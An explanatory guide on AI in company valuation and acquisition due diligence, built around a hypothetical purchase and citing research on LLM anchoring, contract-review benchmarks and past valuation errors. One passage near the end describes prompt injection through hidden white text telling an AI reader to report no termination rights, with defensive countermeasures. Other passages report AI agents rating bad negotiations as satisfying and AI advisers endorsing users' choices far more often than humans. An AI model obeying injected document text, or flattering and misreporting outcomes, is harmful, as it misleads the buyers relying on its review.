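A reviewer can also start with the price and work out what would have to be true for it to be fair. At $200 million and a 9% discount rate, Brook's cash flow would have to grow by about 2.9% a year after year five, instead of the 2.5% the bank assumed, or be about 5.5% higher than forecast in every year. Directors may well have an opinion about whether a pump factory can do that, even if they have none about discount rates.

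*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) applies the method to two much larger companies. To justify the prices at which investors had financed them, OpenAI would need yearly revenue of $1.321 trillion in ten years' time and Anthropic $1.469 trillion. This assumes a 15% discount rate and that a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash. With a 10% rate and a 40% margin, the requirements fall to $347 billion and $386 billion. Working backwards therefore still requires the reviewer to judge which discount rate and margin to use, but it turns an abstract price into a claim about sales that people who know the industry can dispute.

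### How a wanted price shapes the assumptions

Suppose Alder's management is keen to buy Brook and the family refuses to sell for less than about $220 million. The bank values Brook at $189.5 million. An analyst could lower the discount rate from 9% to 8.5%, raise later growth from 2.5% to 2.75% and add 5% to each year's cash flow. Each change is small, and the analyst could probably find a reason for it. Together they raise the value by 18%, to about $224 million.

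This can happen without anyone deciding to mislead the board. An analyst who gets a low value looks for mistakes that made it too low, finds some, and stops once the result is acceptable. Nobody searches as hard for mistakes that made the value too high.

Banks can also have an interest in the result. In a friendly deal, a bank has to show the buyer that the price is below the company's value and show the seller that it is above. In a post partly reprinted by the blog Climateer Investing (2016), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, says banks do this with two magic merger words, "synergy" and "control". Synergy lets both sides claim to have won, because the combined company is supposedly worth more than its parts. Control adds the value of improvements that the buyer will make but may not have specified.

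AI makes it easier to try out assumptions until one set gives the wanted value. *DBOT* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that values listed companies by Damodaran's method. One agent can adjust growth, margins and other inputs to bring the valuation closer to the market price. This is useful for finding out what the market expects, but it could also be used to justify a price that management has already chosen. When Dhar and Sedoc asked for optimistic and pessimistic reports on BYD, a Chinese carmaker, the system wrote convincing versions of each from the same numbers. A reviewer should therefore see the earlier versions of a valuation as well as the last one, with the reason for each changed assumption.

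### Anchoring in language models

The price someone wants can also affect a valuation through anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, people who first saw the number 65 gave higher estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations than people who first saw 10. Language models can show a similar effect, so mentioning the asking price in a prompt could move an AI agent's valuation towards it.

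Researchers often measure anchoring with an index:

Anchoring index = (median answer after the high number − median answer after the low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

Suppose Alder's bank asks an agent to value Brook many times, mentioning a price of $150 million in half the prompts and $250 million in the rest. If the median valuations are $180 million and $220 million, the index is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the price mentioned had no effect, and 1 means the median valuations differed by as much as the prices did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

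Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to 11 language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. For 60 questions, they asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number before asking for an estimate. For the other 40, they first mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. They counted a question as anchored if the number's effect on the answers was statistically significant and above a minimum size.

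| Language model | Anchoring index, higher-or-lower questions | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most affected | 0.50 | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 22.0% |

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were less prone to anchoring than the other models, but they differed little from GPT-4o. On the questions with irrelevant numbers, DeepSeek-R1 showed anchoring slightly more often than GPT-4o (15.0% of questions compared with 12.8%).

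Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to deal work in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, where they had pairs of language models negotiate prices for 161 items from Craigslist, a classified ads site. In some rounds they told the seller to open above its target price, and in some of those they also warned the buyer about the tactic. The table shows the resulting rise in the agreed price as a share of the gap between the two sides' target prices, calculated from the published scores.

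| Buyer | Rise without a warning | Rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning, based on Qwen2.5) | 18% | 0% |

QwQ resisted the high opening offer better than Qwen2.5 in both conditions. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only after a warning, which a seller is unlikely to give. Takenami and colleagues also had the models fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of the 50 negotiations they examined in which GPT-4o played both sides, the buyer's satisfaction scores were higher after the high opening offer, even though the price was worse. An agent's report that a negotiation went well is therefore poor evidence that it did.

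Newer research casts doubt on the advantage of reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched non-reasoning versions, or with the same model with reasoning switched off, on business decisions with answers on a fixed scale. All seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, showed anchoring, meaning that an irrelevant number in the prompt shifted their answers. The average shift was 16% of the length of the scale, ranging from 11% to 20% across models. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it on all five anchoring questions, but only by about 1.5% of the scale, which could be chance.

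Kraishan's matched pairs test the effect of reasoning better than a comparison between unrelated models would, but five questions are a very small sample. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites further evidence for doubt, a study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored to a number even when told to ignore it. A bank therefore can't safely assume that a reasoning model will ignore an asking price.

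The effect may also depend on how much relevant information the model learned in training. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on general knowledge and on invented quantities. The median index was 0 for general knowledge. For the invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, which means the model more or less repeated the number in the prompt. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work finding that models with low confidence in an answer were susceptible to anchors even when the answer was accurate. Brook is a private company, so it has no share price that a model could have learned in training. An agent valuing it would at least have its accounts to go on, but in this respect Brook is more like the invented quantities than the general knowledge.

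*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* fairly objects to calling this a bias, since using the number in the prompt may be rational if it is the only information available. The family's asking price contains some information, because the owners know their business. But Alder wants the valuation to be an independent check on that price, which it can't be if the price has influenced it. The simplest precaution is to leave the price out of the agent's instructions and documents until the first valuation is finished. The bank can also run the test with $150 million and $250 million to find out how much the number affects its own system.

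### AI valuations of real companies

Dhar and Sedoc's system valued BYD at $420 a share in November 2024, above the market price. Damodaran called its report "for the most part, well done", though too long. He also raised three questions that would have framed his own analysis: whether drivers would switch to electric cars as smoothly as the forecast assumed, what role the Chinese government would play, and whether BYD would be confined to the cheaper end of the market, where profit margins are lower. The answer to any of these could change the forecast far more than an error in a formula. The system's scenarios ranged only from $417 to $468 a share, which looks too narrow given how widely professional analysts disagree.

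General-purpose tools did worse. Dhar and Sedoc asked ChatGPT which of several investments it would buy, and when they asked nearly the same question in different words minutes later, it reversed its answers on BYD and Nvidia. Research tools from Google and OpenAI, which search the web before writing a report, relied heavily on other people's published valuations. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the detailed critique covers only one company.

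*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared share prices predicted by AI with later market prices. One set of results covers five models with web search, all now old. GPT-4o was the most accurate over six months, with an average error of 12.5%, while the worst model's was 91%. In nine of the ten averages reported for these models, the predictions were too high. Share prices move for reasons that no valuation could foresee, so such an error doesn't prove that the valuation was unreasonable at the time.

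Earnings forecasts are easier to check, because companies later report the actual figures. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) had language models forecast earnings per share from company filings, and 41.1% of the forecasts fell within the range of analysts' forecasts. When the researchers showed the models the analysts' consensus, that share rose to 59.5%, but the forecasts became less accurate when compared with reported earnings. If Alder's agent reads brokers' reports before it forecasts Brook's market, a result close to the brokers' view isn't independent confirmation.

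### Human errors at TIBCO and SolarCity

People made expensive mistakes in valuations long before they had AI to help them, even in parts that don't depend on judgement, such as the number of shares. In 2014 the software company TIBCO agreed to sell itself to the private equity firm Vista for $24 a share, but the share count used in the sale included about four million restricted shares twice. The total price was therefore about $100 million lower than the parties had believed, as the Delaware Court of Chancery recounted in a 2015 opinion. Reconciling the count with the company's share records would have exposed the mistake.

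Two years later Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar power company, for about $2.6 billion. SolarCity's bank, Lazard, used a discounted cash flow analysis to value the company's shares at between $14.75 and $34.00. On 18 August 2016, more than two weeks after the companies signed, Lazard became aware of a "computational error", according to the passage of Tesla's filing quoted in *Tesla’s S-4 “Background” Disclosure* (2016). Lazard had used SolarCity's own spreadsheets, some of which counted part of the company's projected debt twice. pv magazine's *SolarCity value miscalculated by $400 million in Tesla merger* gives the amount as $400 million, under a revolving credit facility (a loan that a company can draw on and repay as needed). The corrected range was $18.75 to $37.75. According to Fortune (2016), the separate valuation by Tesla and its bank, Evercore, did not contain the error.

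Anyone can check whether these figures are consistent. Tesla's *Registration Statement on Form S-4* lists 100,672,234 SolarCity shares. Dividing $400 million by that number gives $3.97 a share, close to the $4.00 rise in the bottom of the range. The top rose by $3.75, possibly because more employee share options count as shares when the share price is higher. A reviewer who had compared the debt in the spreadsheets with the debt in the loan documents could have found the mistake before the board voted.

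The companies agreed that the correction did not change their view of the deal. At the time of that vote, Tesla's offer was worth $25.13 a share, which was within both ranges. The choice of forecast arguably mattered more, and no recalculation could show which forecast was right. The Wall Street Journal (2016) reported that SolarCity's management had prepared two sets of projections, one of which assumed that the company would have to limit its spending to conserve cash. An analysis based on that set valued the shares at between $5.04 and $20.64, all below the offer.

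In *Valuation Keystone Kops*, a set of NYU Stern slides reviewing the deal, Damodaran concentrates on choices like these. He criticises both banks for using other people's cash flow forecasts, SolarCity's from its own management and Tesla's from analysts at Goldman Sachs. The banks also kept the same discount rates for later years, when they expected both companies to be more mature and so presumably less risky. He calls it a "deadly" mistake to assume that a company will outgrow the economy forever. An arithmetic check of the corrected spreadsheet would not have caught any of these assumptions.

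The Delaware Supreme Court upheld a finding that Tesla had paid a fair price for SolarCity (*In re Tesla Motors Inc Stockholder Litigation*). The shareholders who appealed complained that the trial judge had refused to consider the experts' discounted cash flow analyses, but the court noted that the shareholders themselves had declined to rely on that method at trial.

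## What can AI-assisted due diligence miss, and how is it checked?

A valuation also depends on facts outside the spreadsheet. If Brook's largest customer leaves when the family sells, the sales forecast will be wrong from the first year, however well the bank built the model. Alder's lawyers therefore need to find every contract that lets the other party terminate if the family sells. An AI tool that lists these contracts can miss one at several stages.

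### One query through a data room

*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that German researchers are developing with the law firm GÖRG. LEXI turns each file into text, sorts the files by type, and answers a set of questions about each one, giving a quotation and page number for every answer. A lawyer then accepts, corrects or rejects each answer.

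Such a tool can search only what the seller uploaded. If Brook's staff forgot to upload a side letter that lets a customer leave, no query will find it. Alder can look for gaps by comparing the contracts with the sales ledger. If a customer buys $5 million of pumps a year but has no contract in the data room, Alder should ask Brook why.

Other files are present but can't be read because they are badly scanned or password-protected. LEXI labels these separately so that a lawyer knows to ask for a readable copy. If a tool skips them without saying so, its output looks the same as if the contracts didn't contain the clause.

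Sorting matters because a document's type determines which questions LEXI applies to it. If LEXI files a supply contract under insurance and no lawyer corrects the label, it may never check the contract for a change-of-control clause. In two real German data rooms, with 76 and 73 documents, the best version ranked the correct type first for 98.1% and 95.2% of documents, respectively.

Irrelevant files also make answers harder to find. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six AI models 41 questions about invented financial documents, once with only the files that held the answer and once with the whole data room. Accuracy fell by between 4 points (GPT-5.6 Sol, from 82.9% to 78.9%) and 18 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 85.2% to 67.5%). Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, warns that some of his conclusions depend on the grading method.

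AI tools can also miss changes made by amendments. Suppose a customer signed a contract with Brook in 2015 and an amendment in 2021 that added a right to terminate if Brook is sold. A tool that reads the two documents separately may report the 2015 terms as current. LEXI cannot yet match amendments to their contracts, although its developers plan to add this feature.

An incomplete list of which documents have replaced which can cause an AI tool to miss outdated ones. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave AI models answers that cited outdated internet standards, together with summaries of the old and new versions. With only the summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a list that omitted those replacements, and so showed the old standards as still in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. A warning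 that the list was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models, but some false alarms also returned. The study tested technical standards rather than contracts, but Alder's lawyers would be wise to tell their tool that the seller's contract index may have gaps.

Some termination rights exist only when several clauses are read together. One clause in a Brook contract might forbid assignment without consent. Forty pages earlier, the definitions might count a sale of most of Brook's shares as an assignment, and a third clause might allow termination for any breach. Together, these clauses would let the other party terminate if the shares were sold without its consent, even though the words "change of control" appear nowhere. In Sánchez's whole data room, the models answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly when the answer took two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71%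 when it took five.

The query can also be too narrow. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test built around almost the same query. All three work for Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. In an invented $458 million acquisition, an AI agent must find eight important contracts among other files and review them for change-of-control provisions. One is a licence that stops being exclusive after a sale. A search limited to termination rights could miss that clause, even though the licence may be worth much less to the buyer if competitors can also obtain it.

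An AI tool may also quote a clause that does not exist. LEXI searches the source document for each quotation and highlights any match, so a quotation without a highlight needs checking. This catches invented wording but not a misreading of real wording, so the lawyer still has to read the clause and any exceptions to it.

Finally, a tool may find the right passage and miss its importance. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 21 deal tasks, included an acquisition in which the buyer could choose the closing date. A different date would have changed the payments to shareholders and cut the necessary offer by $1.25 million. Several leading agents noticed this right, but none worked out the saving in any attempt. The researchers, who work for an AI company, report that in most tasks the agents found the relevant information without recognising what it implied.

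### Why missed contracts are harder to find than false alarms

Suppose Brook's data room holds 2,000 contracts and the tool flags 120 of them. A lawyer can read the quoted clause in each flagged contract and discard the false alarms, perhaps in a few days. Any contract the tool missed is among the other 1,880, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest. To be sure of finding it, someone would have to read them all, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

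Researchers measure the two kinds of error separately:

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all contracts that really contain the right

If the lawyers confirm 90 of the 120 flags, precision is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%. They cannot calculate recall yet, because they do not know how many contracts the tool missed. A tool can usually raise recall by flagging more doubtful cases, but this lowers precision. That is often worthwhile for this query, since a lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, while a miss could lose Alder a customer.

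### Checking a sample of the unflagged contracts

To estimate how many termination rights the tool missed, Alder's lawyers can read a random sample of the 1,880 unflagged contracts. Suppose they read 300 and find no termination rights. That is encouraging, but the tool may still have missed some in the other 1,580.

If a share p of the unflagged contracts contained the right, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

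(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

One percent of 1,880 is roughly 19 contracts. If the tool had missed more than that, a sample this clean would have turned up less than one time in twenty. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size, which here gives 3 ÷ 300, also 1%. (An exact calculation, which allows for the lawyers having read 300 of the 1,880, gives 17.)

The sample also sets a lower limit on recall. With 90 confirmed flags and at most 19 misses, recall is at least 90 ÷ 109, or about 83%. Reading 600 contracts instead of 300 would roughly halve the number of possible misses.

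All of this assumes that the lawyers recognise the right whenever they see it. If they overlooked it in a third of the contracts that contained it, the upper bound would rise from 19 to about 28. The sample also has to come from the whole pile. If the lawyers leave out scans that are hard to read, the result doesn't apply to those scans.

### Why the most valuable contracts should all be read

The limit of 19 does not reflect the contracts' value. Missing 19 small orders for office supplies would hardly matter to Alder, but missing one contract with a customer that provides $30 million of Brook's $150 million in sales could make the purchase a mistake. If the tool missed only that contract, the lawyers' random sample of 300 would have a 16% chance (300 ÷ 1,880) of including it.

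The lawyers should therefore read every contract whose loss would change the price or stop the deal, whatever the tool reports. For Brook this might mean 40 documents: the largest customer and supplier contracts, the bank loans, the factory leases and any licences the pumps depend on. At an hour each, that is about a week's work for one lawyer on a $200 million purchase. The lawyers should choose the 40 from sales, purchasing and loan records, because a list from the AI tool could have the same gaps as its answers. They can then sample the remaining contracts.

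### How accurate is AI contract review?

Older research relied on CUAD, a 2021 collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts marked 41 types of clause, and MAUD, a later collection of merger agreements. Both test how well a system reads single contracts in English, not how well it searches a data room of mixed documents.

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 24 newer contracts from US securities filings. At least two lawyers marked each contract, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. The 26 items the models had to find included termination rights, payment terms and liability limits, but not change of control.

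| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 81.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 90.2% |

The researchers work for Onit, which developed Olava Extract. They also chose contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 items, so the documents were probably easier than average. But they did not convert dates and currencies to a common format before marking, so they may have marked some right answers wrong. GPT-5.4 missed the least, which makes it a reasonable choice for Alder's query even though it raised the most false alarms and had the lowest precision in the table.

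A tool's overall accuracy can hide how many clauses it misses. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models three times over the CUAD contracts. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, but missed 18.0% of the clauses that were present. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, 85.6%, but missed only 4.5%. Its accuracy was lower because it reported 19.1% of absent clauses as present, and most of the 41 clause types are absent from most contracts. A buyer choosing by overall accuracy would therefore have picked Llama, which missed four times as many clauses as Gemini.

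Fewer studies compare AI with lawyers on the same documents. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), Harvey's assistant matched or beat a lawyer baseline in five tasks, though suppliers could choose which tasks to enter. A larger comparison from 2026 concerns litigation, where lawyers search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. The law firm Redgrave applied a generative AI tool to 45,004 documents from the opioid industry and compared the results with an older process, in which software ranked the documents and junior contract lawyers decided which were relevant. A subject expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

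| In the sample of 1,000 | Generative AI | Junior lawyers with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Documents selected | 224 | 120 |
| Correctly selected | 64 | 47 |
| Relevant documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |

The recall estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 73 relevant documents. The 95% range is 78% to 94% for the AI and 52% to 75% for the lawyers.

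Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair. The junior lawyers could reject what the older software had found, but nobody filtered the AI's selection. When the same lawyers' decisions are applied to both, recall is 59.5% for the AI and 64% for the older software. Without the lawyers, it is 88% for the AI and 97% for the older software, although reaching 97% would have required people to review far more documents. The AI's apparent advantage came mostly from skipping the lawyers' review, which discarded documents that the expert wanted.

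The expert was not necessarily right. Relevance to a lawsuit is partly a matter of opinion, and Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which professional reviewers disagreed at least as much. It is usually clearer whether a contract contains a termination right, but the result still gives Alder's lawyers a reason to have a second person check some of the flags a junior colleague dismisses.

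Agents score much lower when they must write a complete report than when they only have to find clauses. Harvey's change-of-control test has nine planted problems and 57 criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets all 57. These include adding up the financial exposure and reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report with eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the price.

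The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs 120 private tasks of this kind, five from each of 24 areas of law. In early December 2026, its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* listed OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 first. Astra for Law met 94.4% of the criteria but fully completed only 20.8% of the tasks. At 94.4%, a report with 57 criteria would fail about three. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria, 96.0%, but made 1.68 seriously misleading false statements per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law. Any such statement reduces a task's score to zero, and Muse Spark's overall score was 8.9%.

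Agents seem to do better when they check their own drafts. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, by Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), reports that agents that checked and then revised a draft completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average. That difference is substantial because the best model in the May test completed only 7.1% of tasks, though agents that check their drafts may also be better in other ways.

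Tests on a bank's or law firm's own deals would be more informative, but they are often small. A human expert checked 41 of LEXI's answers and found them all correct. By the same calculation as for Brook's contracts, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

### What the documents cannot reveal: JPMorgan and Frank

Even an AI tool that reads every document perfectly does not help if the documents are false. In 2021 JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a start-up that helped American students apply for financial aid. Its founder, Charlie Javice, had told the bank that Frank had about 4.25 million customers, when it had fewer than 300,000.

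JPMorgan asked for proof of Frank's customer numbers. According to US prosecutors, Javice first asked Frank's head of engineering to generate artificial customer records, and he refused. She then paid an outside data scientist to create them and sent the file to a data company that was to verify the numbers for the bank. The company confirmed that the file had more than 4.25 million rows but did not check whether they described real people.

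The bank found out after closing, when it sent marketing emails to about 400,000 of the supposed customers. The bank alleged in its lawsuit that only 28% of the emails arrived, compared with 99% in a normal campaign. A jury convicted Javice of fraud in March 2025, and a judge later sentenced her to just over seven years in prison.

AI might have detected oddities in the invented records, such as implausible combinations of age and address. But whoever creates a false file can also use software to make it consistent, and a tool that compares it only with the seller's other documents may find nothing wrong. JPMorgan needed evidence from outside Frank. Of 100 names picked at random from a list of 4.25 million, only about seven would have belonged to real customers, so even a small test could have exposed the fraud. Javice had cited privacy as a reason not to hand over customer names, but an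 independent firm could have contacted a sample without showing the names to the bank.

### Interviews and outside confirmation

Alder's team should question Brook's managers as well as read their files. Contracts may show that a customer can leave, but not that its purchasing manager has already complained twice about late deliveries. The team should ask for accounts it can check, such as how Brook won its three largest customers and which orders it lost last year. Interviewing the sales and production managers separately makes contradictions easier to notice. AI can suggest questions by listing inconsistencies between documents, but the interviewers have to follow up on vague answers.

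People with something to hide can lie in an interview too, so the most important facts need confirmation from someone else. Alder's accountants can ask Brook's bank for its balances, compare reported sales with payments received, and count the stock in the warehouse. Lawyers can check ownership and court records in public registers. With the family's permission, Alder can call the largest customers, although sellers often delay these calls until late in the process because they don't want customers to hear about the sale.

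The reply must reach Alder directly. A bank statement that Brook's finance manager forwards is still a document from the seller. The same is true of an outside firm's count if the firm counts only what the seller sent it.

### Keeping deal data confidential

More checking exposes more of Brook's information to more people and systems. An NDA usually lets a bidder share documents with its advisers and requires it to return or destroy them if the deal fails. Alder's lawyers need to establish whether the AI supplier counts as a permitted recipient, and whether they can delete everything the tool has stored, including the searchable index, chat histories and backups. They need to establish both even if the supplier promises not to train models on the data. A court can also order a company to disclose saved chats.

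Wilkie, Southee and colleagues point out in *M&A-I?* (2026) that how a tool processes confidential data depends heavily on its configuration. Alder should find out which countries the servers are in, which subcontractors can see the files and how long each keeps a copy. If Brook has employees in Germany, for example, EU law restricts sending their personal data outside the European Economic Area without approved safeguards.

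Alder also needs to limit access among its own staff. If the two companies compete for some customers, Alder's sales staff must not see Brook's prices before closing, because the companies are still rivals under competition law. An assistant that uses every uploaded file to answer questions could reveal those prices to anyone who asks. The lawyers can test this by logging in with a salesperson's account and asking for Brook's prices.

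Alder is listed, so news of the purchase may be inside information, meaning unpublished facts likely to move its share price. Anyone who trades on it may be breaking the law, and EU rules require listed companies to keep a list of people who have access to it. An AI agent can leak the news just by searching the web for "Alder acquisition of Brook Pumps", which reveals the deal to the search company. It is safest to turn off web search in the workspace that holds the data room and do public research separately, without naming the buyer.

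The seller's documents can also mislead the tool. A file may contain white text on a white page that instructs an AI reader to report no termination rights. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. Alder can compare the text the software extracts with the visible page and investigate any difference. It should also prevent an agent reading the seller's files from sending emails or changing other documents, in case it follows an instruction that nobody noticed.

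A seller can also influence the result without hidden text. Brook's advisers might, in good faith, provide a summary stating that none of the important contracts restricts a sale. Shah and colleagues cite research in which language models relied too heavily on false legal sources that looked authoritative. Alder's lawyers should run the query on the contracts before giving the tool the summary, then ask Brook about any discrepancy between the tool's answer and the summary.

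## Why do people still make the decision, and does their review improve it?

After the lawyers and accountants have reported their findings, somebody still has to decide whether Alder should buy Brook. In Datasite's survey, 43% of dealmakers said AI already makes better deal decisions than people in some scenarios, but a similar share wanted people to keep the decision to sign. Better AI would weaken only some of the four main arguments for leaving the decision with people.

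### Reasons to leave the decision with people

Deals offer few chances to learn. A bank that makes 100,000 small loans soon finds out which borrowers fail to repay and can train a model on the results. Alder buys too few companies for that, and Brook will differ from the last company it bought in its products, owners and customers. Alder will never know what would have happened if it had not done the deal. In *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era*, Bhidé argues that neither conventional statistics nor language models help much with this kind of uncertainty.

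Better AI would weaken this argument. Software can compare Brook with thousands of past acquisitions, far more than any executive could remember. But it can't learn from results that nobody recorded, such as how those buyers would have done without their purchases. The lack of feedback is also a reason to doubt human judgment, since a chief executive who has made three acquisitions has had little chance to learn from them.

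Some information comes only from meeting people. When Datasite asked which skills would be hardest for AI to replicate, the answers included managing relationships and judging whether someone is trustworthy. Brook's sales manager might mention over lunch that she plans to leave when the family does, but she probably wouldn't put it in an email. AI is making some progress in this area. *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* (2025) describes a system by Sawhney and colleagues that analyzes the words and voices on merger conference calls for signs of financial risk. People can also learn less from a meeting than they think. JPMorgan's executives negotiated with Frank's founder and still believed her customer numbers.

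Someone must also choose the company's goals. Suppose that borrowing to buy Brook would make Alder's shareholders $12 million better off on average, but with a 5% chance that Alder would run short of cash in a recession. Even if both numbers were correct, they would not settle whether the gain is worth the risk, or how much the jobs at Brook's factory should count. AI could work out from past votes how much risk Alder's board usually accepts, but the directors would still have to decide whether to accept as much this time. More accurate predictions therefore do not weaken this reason for having people make the decision.

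Finally, someone must answer for the choice. If the purchase fails, shareholders can vote out the directors and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The directors may also have to defend their decision in court, because they have their own legal duties. Software has no job, savings or reputation to lose. Its supplier could agree to pay for certain errors, but the supplier didn't choose to buy Brook. This argument would hold even if AI made better forecasts than any person. It assumes that the person had a real chance to decide otherwise, and a director who can't test a valuation may be held responsible for a decision he didn't control.

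### How well do human acquirers judge?

The case for giving AI a larger role starts with the record of human buyers. In 1986 the economist Richard Roll proposed that many takeovers happen because the buyer's managers are too sure of their own valuation, an idea he called the hubris hypothesis. He linked it to the winner's curse, the tendency for the bidder who most overestimates an item's value to win the auction.

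Suppose Brook is worth $190 million and five companies bid for it. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest estimate will on average be about $23 million too high, even if no bidder is an optimist by nature, so a winner that bids its full estimate will pay about $213 million. A careful bidder allows for this by offering less than its estimate, but a manager with hubris sees no need to.

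Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked for overconfidence among the chief executives of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They wanted a measure that did not depend on how the acquisitions turned out, so they examined how the executives managed their own stock options. Companies often pay executives partly in these options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Because executives' salaries and savings already depend heavily on the company, they should usually exercise options that are well in profit and invest the money elsewhere. Some chief executives instead held such options until expiry, and typically did worse than if they had diversified.

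Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. If other chief executives made one in 10% of years, the overconfident ones would make one in about 15.5% of years. Investors also reacted worse to their bids. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% on average, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. For a buyer worth $2 billion, that would be a loss of $18 million compared with $2.4 million.

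Executives who kept their options because they knew good news that investors didn't should have gained by keeping them, but these executives did not. They also preferred to pay in cash and to buy companies in other industries, which does not suggest a taste for risk. Malmendier and Tate found similar results when they instead used press articles that described chief executives as confident or optimistic. Overconfidence therefore seems the best explanation, although the data are more than thirty years old and come from companies that are probably much larger than Alder.

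The sums at stake can be very large. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, calculated that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of acquisitions from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with 1.6 cents in the 1980s. When a buyer overpays, the target's shareholders normally gain what the buyer's shareholders lose, but from 1998 through 2001 the buyers' losses exceeded the targets' gains by $134 billion, according to an earlier version of the study.

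A small number of purchases by companies with extremely high share prices caused the huge loss, and without them the acquirers' shareholders would have gained, so these totals do not show that most acquirers overpay. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a summary of related work by the same three economists, reports that shareholders lost 5.9 cents per dollar spent on listed companies but gained, on average, when their company bought a private one. Brook is private, so Alder's prospects may be better than the worst figures suggest. All these studies measure how investors reacted within days of an announcement, and investors can also be wrong about a deal.

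Advisers may not restrain an overconfident buyer, because many earn most of their fee only if the deal closes. Suppose Alder's bank will receive 1% of the price on completion. It earns $2 million if Alder pays $200 million, $2.2 million if Alder pays $220 million, and nothing if Alder doesn't buy. The bank therefore gains far more from closing the deal than from raising the price. A banker who wants Alder's business again has a reason to give honest advice, but that reason may be weak because Alder rarely buys companies.

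### Would AI be a better judge?

An AI system earns no completion fee and gains no prestige from running a larger company, so it might resist the enthusiasm that leads people to overpay. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) supports this. It compared the advice that people and language models gave on written investment scenarios, and reports that the models were better at spotting fraud and at resisting pressure from an investor who wanted a particular answer. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because some people gave replies that were too short or off topic, while the models always produced usable advice.

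Other evidence suggests that AI can make overconfidence worse. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chose how much to donate and then discussed the choice with a person or a language model. The AI advisers endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Neither kind of advice changed donations by a statistically significant amount. Giving to charity is also very different from buying a company, but an adviser that usually agrees is of little use to a chief executive who wants to buy Brook.

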